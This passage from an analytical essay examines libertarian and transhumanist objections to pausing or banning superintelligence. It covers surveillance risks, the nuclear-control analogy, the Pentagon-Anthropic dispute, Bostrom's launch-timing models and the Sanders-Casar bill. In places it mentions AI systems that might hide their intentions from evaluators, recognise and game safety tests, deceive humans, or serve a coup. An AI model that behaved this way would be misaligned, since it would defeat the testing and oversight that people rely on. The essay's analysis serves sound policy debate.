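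That argument depends on stopping AI development in time. Peter Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can greatly speed up the development of a more harmful one. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly good enough at AI research for everyday use to need close supervision. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty signed today might have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it.

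### Whether the powers would ever end

Libertarians have long argued that emergency powers outlast emergencies. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs showed that the American government grew during each great crisis of the twentieth century and never shrank all the way back. In 1943, for example, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still withhold it today.

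Surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a closer comparison. The National Security Agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the public did not learn the full extent until Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A government oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The programme ran for about fourteen years, but a free press exposed it and an elected legislature ended it in 2015.

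In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that regimes such as the Soviet Union weakened largely because new leaders lost faith in the system, partly after comparing their countries with richer and freer ones. He worried that the leaders of a world government would have no other countries to compare theirs with. Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance overall that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and 25% if only one remains. He also warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for uniting the world.

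Caplan's numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is useful for judging the draft treaty. The treaty would leave nearly 200 countries in place, with their own armies and newspapers, and it relies on two rival powers checking on each other. That is much closer to the world Caplan thinks safe than to the one he fears. The treaty would become more dangerous if AI development came to need so little compute that those powers had to build a single system for watching everyone.

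The investor Peter Thiel put a similar fear in religious terms in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, which reporters later described from recordings. He argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety, and he mentioned Yudkowsky as the type of person he had in mind. Theology aside, Thiel is right that fear of extinction is among the most persuasive reasons for a world government. But that would be true whether or not the danger was real, so it isn't evidence that AI is or isn't dangerous. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose software helps governments combine and search data about people, which suggests that state surveillance can grow without a pause in AI development.

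Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, thinks people worry far too much about a permanent halt to AI development. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares them to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

There are precedents for both Grace's view and Matthew Barnett's. Scientists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, agreed on safety guidelines the next year and resumed. Germany suspended part of its nuclear power industry for three months in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and closed its last reactors in 2023. The geneticists could show that containment worked well enough to go ahead. AI developers may find this much harder, because a capable system might hide its intentions during a test. Barnett thought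 that proof of safety could take decades. Grace's argument also concerns only the halt, and a government could let AI development resume but keep its inspectors, chip registers and files on researchers.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

Michael Huemer denies that the state has any general right to command, but his 2020 blog post *The Case for Tyranny* presents an argument for an intrusive state. He calls it an important argument against liberty that is hard to answer.

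He begins with the value of the future. If humanity lasts another million years at its present size, about 100 trillion more people will live. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of 100 million lives. He then observes that technology becomes more potent, becomes cheaper and easier to use, and remains open to abuse. If those trends continue long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything. His example is a cheap device for genetic engineering that lets an amateur make a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. Humanity has 8 billion members, and at least one would use such a power. Huemer considers three ways to prevent this:

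- Targeted restrictions would control only the most dangerous technologies. This has worked so far because there are few of them, but people may not foresee every new one.
- Defensive technologies would protect people against the main threats. Huemer doubts that they would keep up, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
- Tyranny, or the end of privacy, would mean monitoring everyone at all times, government officials above all, so that others could step in as soon as anyone tried to destroy the world.

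Huemer left a fourth entry blank and asked his readers to fill it in. One reader replied that the state has been the best tool ever invented for a small group that wants to destroy a whole people, and is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said this did not solve the problem of dangerous individuals. When others suggested better moral education, he answered that every culture already teaches people not to murder, which makes murder rare but not rare enough. Even if only one person in a billion would use a world-destroying device in a given year, that would be eight people worldwide.

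Nick Bostrom had reached a similar conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity would have drawn one if people could make nuclear bombs at home from common materials. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless humanity leaves its present condition, in which police can prevent few crimes in advance, no one can reliably enforce global agreements, and people's motives vary widely.

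Bostrom also describes what leaving that condition might involve. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers for analysis. If the software flags something suspicious, an officer looks at the pictures and may send a drone or the police. Bostrom does not recommend building this now, and he accepts that it could make a tyranny permanent. He argues that if the urn contains a black ball of this kind, a civilisation that cannot police everyone will not survive drawing it.

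Huemer's argument makes Hanson's harder for libertarians to rely on, because both start from the fact that technology gets cheaper. If dangerous AI becomes so cheap that a ban would have to reach home computers, then without a ban anyone could build it at home. Libertarians can easily reject the surveillance a ban would need if they think cheap AI will stay fairly harmless, but if they think it could kill millions, they have to explain why leaving it alone would be better or supply the answer Huemer leaves blank.

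Under total surveillance, Huemer wants people to watch officials most closely of all, but no government has ever accepted that, and the officials would run the cameras. A state that monitored its citizens but kept its own secrets would still leave a small group able to destroy the world.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Supporters of a treaty often answer fears of a police state by pointing to controls on nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities with some 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. It does this without a world government or surveillance of people's homes. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine countries have them.

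Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* treats the same history as a failure. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and four others have since joined them. The essay credits American power for most of the restraint, because allies under American protection saw less need for their own bombs. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the alliances, but Kennedy's fear suggests that together they achieved a good deal.

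An AI treaty that worked as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would still fail by MIRI's standard. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war, whereas MIRI believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

Another difference is that enriched uranium is still expensive and difficult to make after eighty years, and nobody can copy a bomb the way they can copy a trained model. Nuclear inspectors can therefore keep visiting similar kinds of sites, while AI inspectors might have to cover progressively smaller computers each year. Few people outside governments, laboratories and the power industry want enriched uranium, but more than a billion people use AI, so far more people would notice controls on AI and want them relaxed.

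AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, at least for now. One Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and a single Dutch company makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could track nearly all new AI chips by watching a few factories. But a treaty that relied on this would work only as long as dangerous AI needed large numbers of such chips.

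### How the Pentagon used its power over Anthropic

A recent dispute shows how a government can treat an AI company that refuses its demands. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to let the Defense Department use its model Claude for classified work. The contract ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that find and kill people with no human involved. In Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball says the Trump administration expanded the contract in July 2025 with much the same restrictions. That autumn a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, decided the restrictions were too onerous. Anthropic gave way on some points but refused to drop the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

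The Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and declared the company a supply-chain risk, when it could simply have bought from another supplier. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude, at least in their military work. Governments usually reserve that label for companies they suspect a foreign rival controls, such as Huawei.

Two courts reached different conclusions in 2026 about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models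 was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

This is good evidence for the libertarian fear of abuse, because officials punished a company for insisting on limits that protected citizens from surveillance and autonomous weapons. The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to any other developer that keeps the power to correct its model after selling it, since that power lets the developer influence the model. A government that controlled every large group of chips could make the same demands with a much stronger threat, and judges might again defer to it when it cited national security.

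But the Pentagon did all this with procurement and security powers it already had, without a licensing law or a treaty. Officials similarly used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market in June. Keeping AI free of regulation would not have protected the company. The California ruling also shows that a constitutional right can restrain officials even on security matters, though Anthropic would have no such protection against a foreign inspector or an international council.

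### Power without a ban

Supporters of a treaty reply that AI could concentrate power far more if governments did not restrict it. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers. But they expect that without a treaty, a private company, perhaps working with government agencies, will build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the superintelligence obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history.

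*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order. In October 1989 the East German security forces let a huge demonstration in Leipzig go ahead instead of shooting, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Machines that could do those jobs and were loyal to one person, whether a president, a general or the head of a company, would remove that check.

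Libertarians can answer with Hanson's figures. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, competitors soon catch up with the leader, and no company stays powerful enough to rule anyone. This reply is fair if progress is gradual, but it fails if the leader's AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months is decisive, or if a government uses the leading AI to shut out the others.

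The fear of a private takeover and the fear of a police state therefore rest on different forecasts. If powerful AI spreads quickly, a monopoly is less likely, but enforcing a ban requires more and more surveillance. If it stays in the enormous data centres of a few companies, their owners are more dangerous, but governments can supervise them without monitoring anyone's home computer, so libertarians who expect this outcome have less reason to fear the enforcement of a treaty.

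A ban that bound governments would also keep them from having the most powerful AI. The draft treaty applies to states and their armies as well as companies, and the United States and China would each have good reason to catch the other cheating. But both might accept weaker inspections of military sites to protect their secrets, and the draft lets inspectors treat sensitive facilities differently. If those exceptions grew, the ban would restrict citizens but not their governments.

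Existing models could also make surveillance much cheaper, and the treaty would leave them in use. The East German Stasi needed thousands of people to listen to its recordings, and a language model can now do much of that work. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would address this danger directly. Even a strict libertarian could support it because it would restrict officials instead of developers, and enforcing it would not require counting chips.

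## What delay would cost people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year. Many opponents of a pause expect superintelligence to cure the diseases that cause most of these deaths, and perhaps ageing itself. If they are right, a law that delays superintelligence will cause deaths, even though the people who pass it harm no one directly.

### How a pause could kill by omission

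The argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would lead to treatments that prevent most deaths.
2. A one-year pause would make those treatments arrive a year later.
3. About 60 million people would therefore die who would otherwise have lived.
4. Whoever imposes the pause is responsible for their deaths.

Most of the deaths caused by a pause would come after it ended. Doctors would need years to test the new treatments and bring them to everyone, so most people who die next year would die with or without a pause. If the treatments would reach everyone in 2040 without a pause and in 2041 with one, the pause would cause deaths in 2040, and nobody can name the victims in advance.

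Sixty-two million is about 0.8% of the 8 billion people alive. If superintelligence would save all 62 million, a year's pause saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. People who put the risk at 1% will rarely believe that a year of safety work could do that. But someone who puts it at 20% and thinks a year's work would remove a tenth of it expects the risk to fall by two points, and should welcome the pause.

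The fourth step is the most disputed. A law that pauses AI development uses force against people who might have found a cure, so legislators who vote for it are more like someone who blocks an ambulance than someone who drives past an accident without helping. But it is acceptable to block an ambulance that is about to hit a crowd, so the legislators' blame depends on how dangerous the AI is.

### When launching beats never launching

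*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms only to people who exist or will exist anyway, and leaves future generations for later work. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do, because the patient, unlike a healthy person with a revolver, will soon die if he does nothing.

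Suppose people have L₀ years left on average without superintelligence and L₁ years with it, and let p be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. If nobody ever launches it, people get L₀ years. If someone launches it now, they get L₁ years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which averages (1 − p) × L₁. Launching therefore gives people more years if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀, or equivalently p < 1 − L₀/L₁.

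Bostrom sets L₀ at 40, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For L₁ he imagines medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy person of that age in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. The limit on p is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. He also works out the limit for a gain of only 20 years, and for cases in which life after superintelligence is better as well as longer:

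| Years left after a successful launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even the lowest of these limits is far above the median expert's estimate of the danger. But these limits are averages, and individual limits vary widely. If success adds 20 years of life, the same rule gives a limit of 25% for a young adult with 60 years left and 69% for an old person with nine.

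In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, he calls this only plausible. "Plausible" is more accurate, because the result depends on superintelligence actually delivering the extra years, and to nearly everyone. If only one person in ten received the 1,400-year life and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%.

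### How long to wait for safer AI

Few supporters of a pause want it to be permanent, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In his model, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before AI is launched (m₀) and a 1 in 1,400 chance each year after a successful launch (m₁). The risk p shrinks at a rate r as safety work continues.

Waiting a little longer has a cost and two benefits. Some people die before the launch and lose their chance of a very long life. Those who survive face a smaller risk when it comes, and they have had a little more ordinary life in the meantime. The cost and the benefits balance when

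p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to this level, and to launch at once if it is already lower. For example, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch level is 18.6%. From a starting risk of 20%, people should wait eight months. From 50% they should wait 9.4 years, and from 5% they should not wait at all. Bostrom gives these results for other rates:

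| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The longest waits come when safety research progresses at a rate in the middle of the range. If it achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting, and if it moves very fast, they don't need to wait long. (Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31. A reader found the error by recomputing the figures, and applying the formula confirms the correction.)

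The model's death rate is much too high for short delays. If one person in 40 died each year, the world would have 200 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number. Bostrom picked the rate so that people would have 40 years left on average, but most people face a low risk of death for decades and a high one at the end. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the launch level in the example above falls from 18.6% to roughly 6%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% rises from eight months to about 11 years. These estimates are rough because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, on Bostrom's own premises, the best delays are often much longer than those in his tables.

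### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Many people care less about benefits the further off they are. Bostrom models this with a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes an extra year of life a thousand years from now worth almost nothing today. Forty years of expected life then count as about 18, and 1,400 years as only about 33. The highest acceptable risk in the simple model falls from 97% to 44%, so if the risk is 50% and safety is not improving, people should never launch.

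Bostrom then supposes that life after superintelligence is twice as good, which makes an earlier launch more attractive. Finally, he lets extra years matter less the more of them a person already has. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, though on a plain count of years the bet is fair. He uses a curve from health economics on which ten times as much life is worth about 5.5 times as much. With safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each adjustment added to the previous ones, the best delays are:

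| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The adjustments change the delay less than one might expect, and the remaining risk is still high. Under the last set of assumptions, people who wait for the best moment launch with a risk of 18% to 22%. If safety work halves the remaining risk each year, the risk at launch is about 4%.

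According to Bostrom, giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date even earlier. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose in a catastrophe and more to gain from success, and the old and ill may not live long enough to benefit from better odds. He also considers the view that a life is complete after about seventy years. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best date is significantly later.

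He rejects that view because he thinks people tire of old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value more life. But it also suggests that most of these patients considered a year in their present health at least eleven-twelfths as good as a healthy one, so most of the improvement would have to come from something other than health for life after superintelligence to be twice as good.

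### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may not improve at a steady rate. Before anyone has a system ready to launch, researchers can study only weaker ones. Afterwards they can run the real system in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario he assumes these rates:

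| Time since the system was ready | Share of remaining risk removed, per year |
|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% |
| Next year | 25% |
| Next five years | 5% |
| Later | 2% |

At these rates the risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months, and the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. If such a system existed today, the best pause would last 3.6 months at an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. If the system were five years away and developers could hurry, then at a risk of 20% or 50% they should build it as fast as possible and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, a policy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch 3.7 years sooner than if they neither hurried nor paused.

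The rates are assumptions. Researchers have found deception in recent models by studying those models directly, which gives the rates some support. But if a system can hide its aims from the people examining it, the early burst of progress could be much smaller.

Bostrom also works out what developers should do if they don't know the risk but can test for it. In his model, a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time, so repeated failures are a reason to wait and repeated passes are a reason to launch. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both cases, because developers can respond to what they learn instead of keeping to a fixed date. A system that recognised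 a test and behaved well during it would undo much of this benefit.

In his models, a longer pause is best when the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it at a moderate pace, or when people could expect to live long without superintelligence. If medicine had already cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. It would grow to almost 15 years if people also discounted the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. The best pause would be shorter if near-superintelligent systems made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons.

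The risks of a pause also depend on who does the pausing. Bostrom is most favourable to the leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up, though he admits that the leading companies are only months apart. A government moratorium could last much longer, but it might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted the military, it could also move AI work out of public view. He fears that a worldwide ban would become permanent, and that the controls needed to enforce it could lead to totalitarianism. A short agreement between the United States and China to suspend their largest training runs, with inspectors checking that the data centres were idle, would avoid some of these dangers.

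A temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water and keeps putting it off. If whoever is in charge at the time is healthy and not very old, they may always have good personal reasons to wait another decade, while older and sicker people die.

Peter Barnett points out that enforcement needs far more surveillance once a dangerous model exists, which is a serious difficulty for the plan to pause late. A late pause also needs inspectors, tests and legal powers that nobody can create in a week, so a legislator who accepted Bostrom's slogan would have reason to start preparing them now. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

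### Why future generations change the answer

Bostrom is also known for arguing the opposite. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even a very long delay in technological progress can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. That paper counted everyone who might ever live. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a thousand-year delay would lose a millionth of that time, while extinction would lose all of it. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in a million.

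If superintelligence were delayed by a thousand years, people now alive would die without it. By the simple rule, they should prefer an immediate launch unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing them. Bostrom said in 2003 that his conclusion needed modifying for anyone who counts only existing people, so the two papers do not contradict each other. He has changed whose interests he counts but, as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead!*, he has not withdrawn his warnings about extinction.

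Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One forum reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from nearly 19% to about 6%. Wherever immediate launch had been best in the original table, the best wait became at least four years.

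Matthew Barnett, who opposed an indefinite pause in 2023, gives people now alive even more weight than Bostrom does. He thinks policy should usually aim to benefit the billions of people who exist or soon will, because claims about what will happen in millions of years are too speculative to outweigh their interests. He favours acceleration because it would bring these people better medicine and more wealth sooner. He also has a commercial interest in it as a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work.

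Another participant in the forum discussion defended this priority by pointing to how people behave. The participant cited falling birth rates around the world, the focus of nearly all political debate on people now alive, and a survey in which people did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it straightforwardly. Bostrom agreed that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. But this evidence shows only that people care less about the distant future than about the present. An early launch would be justified only if they cared hardly at all about the distant future, because a willingness to give up a tenth of a very long life is enough to justify delaying the launch by years.

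### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader used this to propose a hypothetical machine that would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies, so the simple rule treats the two equally. The reader thought almost everyone would find the machine horrifying. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

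Bostrom answered that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy. It does not settle whether a launch is acceptable because it leaves out fairness and the declining value of extra years, so he went on to other models. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The machine would also leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and people who care about equality may object to that more than to a danger everyone shares.

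His first point is correct, and critics who say he recommends a 97% risk misread him. But the parallel also applies to his later models, with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it each year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%. Few people would use a machine that killed a third of humanity to give the rest very long lives. His second point is weaker, because a company that launches a superintelligence is taking a particular action that it knows might kill everyone, not just letting technology advance.

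### Other routes to a longer life

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Several forum readers complained that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. If there is a one in five chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive the same 1,400 years, their average life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years instead of 40, and the limit on acceptable risk falls from 97% to 78%. With an even chance, the limit falls to 49%.

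Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve frozen people well enough for later revival, but almost nobody signs up. Anti-ageing medicine would be more popular, though researchers have made slow progress. AI short of superintelligence might speed up their work, which he counts as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

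That reply affects the choice between laws. A ban on superintelligence alone, unlike a pause on all models stronger than today's, would allow the weaker AI that might help to slow ageing. If that AI led to longer lives, the harm from waiting would shrink each year.

Readers also objected that a failed launch might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom's formula gives every failure a value of zero. If some failures are worse than that, the acceptable risk is lower than he calculates, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much lower.

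### Accepting the gamble for other people

A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but nobody could launch a superintelligence only for those who wanted it. Launching one would endanger 8 billion people, including children and healthy young adults who could wait. Häggström finds it shocking that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a complete ban, and asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

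He also doubts that the model describes what people want. He expects that the average person would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. The American polls on superhuman AI give him some support, but the pollsters did not offer people a thousand years of life in return, and a dying person might answer differently.

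Häggström's most alarming example is the advice to launch immediately at a 95% risk. That result comes from the simplest timing model, where safety work achieves nothing and a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. With a 3% discount rate, the best policy in the same case is never to launch. Häggström has a stronger point when he says that the paper's narrow scope lets Bostrom disown conclusions that others will draw from it. When a forum reader made the same complaint, Bostrom said people might plausibly misuse the paper this way, and that he had no particular talent for staying on message.

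Bostrom also told his critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may deserve a vote in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which different ethical theories share power, so its implications are worth working out. On the question of who should decide, he replied that a patient can make the final choice about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who may act on the result when the people affected disagree.

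Libertarians who argue from rights cannot easily oppose a pause with the calculation, because it adds up years of life across everyone and offsets some people's deaths with other people's gains. Nozick's side-constraints rule out that kind of reasoning.

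## Which objections apply to the laws now proposed

Libertarians and transhumanists have more reason to oppose the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act than any other AI bill in Congress. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill has not become law. Most other American AI bills, and the AI laws already in force, require much less of developers, so a strong objection to the ban may have little force against them.

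### What the ban would forbid

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as either AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

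Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had published a summary with a broader definition, covering any system that could "match or exceed" people across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so the broader definition might have outlawed a product people were already using. The newer definition covers only AI that does better than people, though the release does not specify whether it must beat an average person or the best expert in each field.

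The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe these among them:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
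- helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the separate pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust that threshold each year. The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or deploy any they had not yet released, until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules. Whoever controlled the department's appointments could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, a licensing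 system would require developers to submit plans before starting work on a model and get approval before releasing it.

People who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this legal action dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

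### Whether the bill outlaws today's AI

In November 2026 Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the bill would punish people who make current AI for what future AI might do. His best evidence comes from the sponsors, who warn in their press release that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as the ban took effect.

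He also complains that the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, appears once in the bill without a definition. The bill relies instead on a listed trait, automating or "greatly" accelerating AI research. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable. But Schlangen points out that "greatly" does not qualify "automate", so a model that automated research might be illegal even if it sped the work up very little.

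Other traits on the list are also hard to apply. For example, a poker program that bluffs deceives humans, but few people would call it a step towards superintelligence. The ban on possession matters more as good models become available to download, because it could make someone a criminal for having a copy on a home computer.

American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid, or that let prosecutors choose their targets freely. The phrase "could lead to" is open to challenge on these grounds because it sets no minimum probability. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime, estimate its risk, and decide without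 guidance how much risk was enough. But the Court said it did not doubt laws under which a jury assesses the risk of what a defendant actually did. A prosecution over an actual model might survive on that ground, at least for abilities that experts can test, such as hacking. A vagueness challenge to the pause is much less likely to succeed, since developers can count operations.

Schlangen's objection to punishing recklessness is weaker. In American criminal law, someone is usually reckless only if they knowingly ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so an honest accident would not be enough. A law that covered only people who wanted to build an AI that kills everyone would almost never apply. The length of the sentence is harder to defend. Federal law allows at most eight years for involuntary manslaughter, so a person who recklessly built a model that never hurt anybody could spend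 longer in prison than one who recklessly killed someone. The sponsors compare their penalty to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the federal law against helping a terrorist power's nuclear programme, which also carries up to 20 years, covers only people who act wilfully or knowingly.

### The sponsors' answer and a narrower ban

Casar seems to intend the bill's effect on existing AI. He said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. At the launch he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also said it would not pause all AI systems, and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let the companies build more advanced models when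 their own leaders admit they are losing control.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes that has good reason to want a law that stops existing systems. The sponsors also want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that companies might be able to keep altered versions of their models. But a developer, an investor or someone with a downloaded model still can't tell from this what would be a crime.

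Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the situation, and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Such a bill could regulate what a company does instead of what its model can do. For example, it could forbid developers from letting AI systems design and train a new frontier model unless named employees approved each main step. Existing models would stay legal, and nobody would go to prison for owning a copy.

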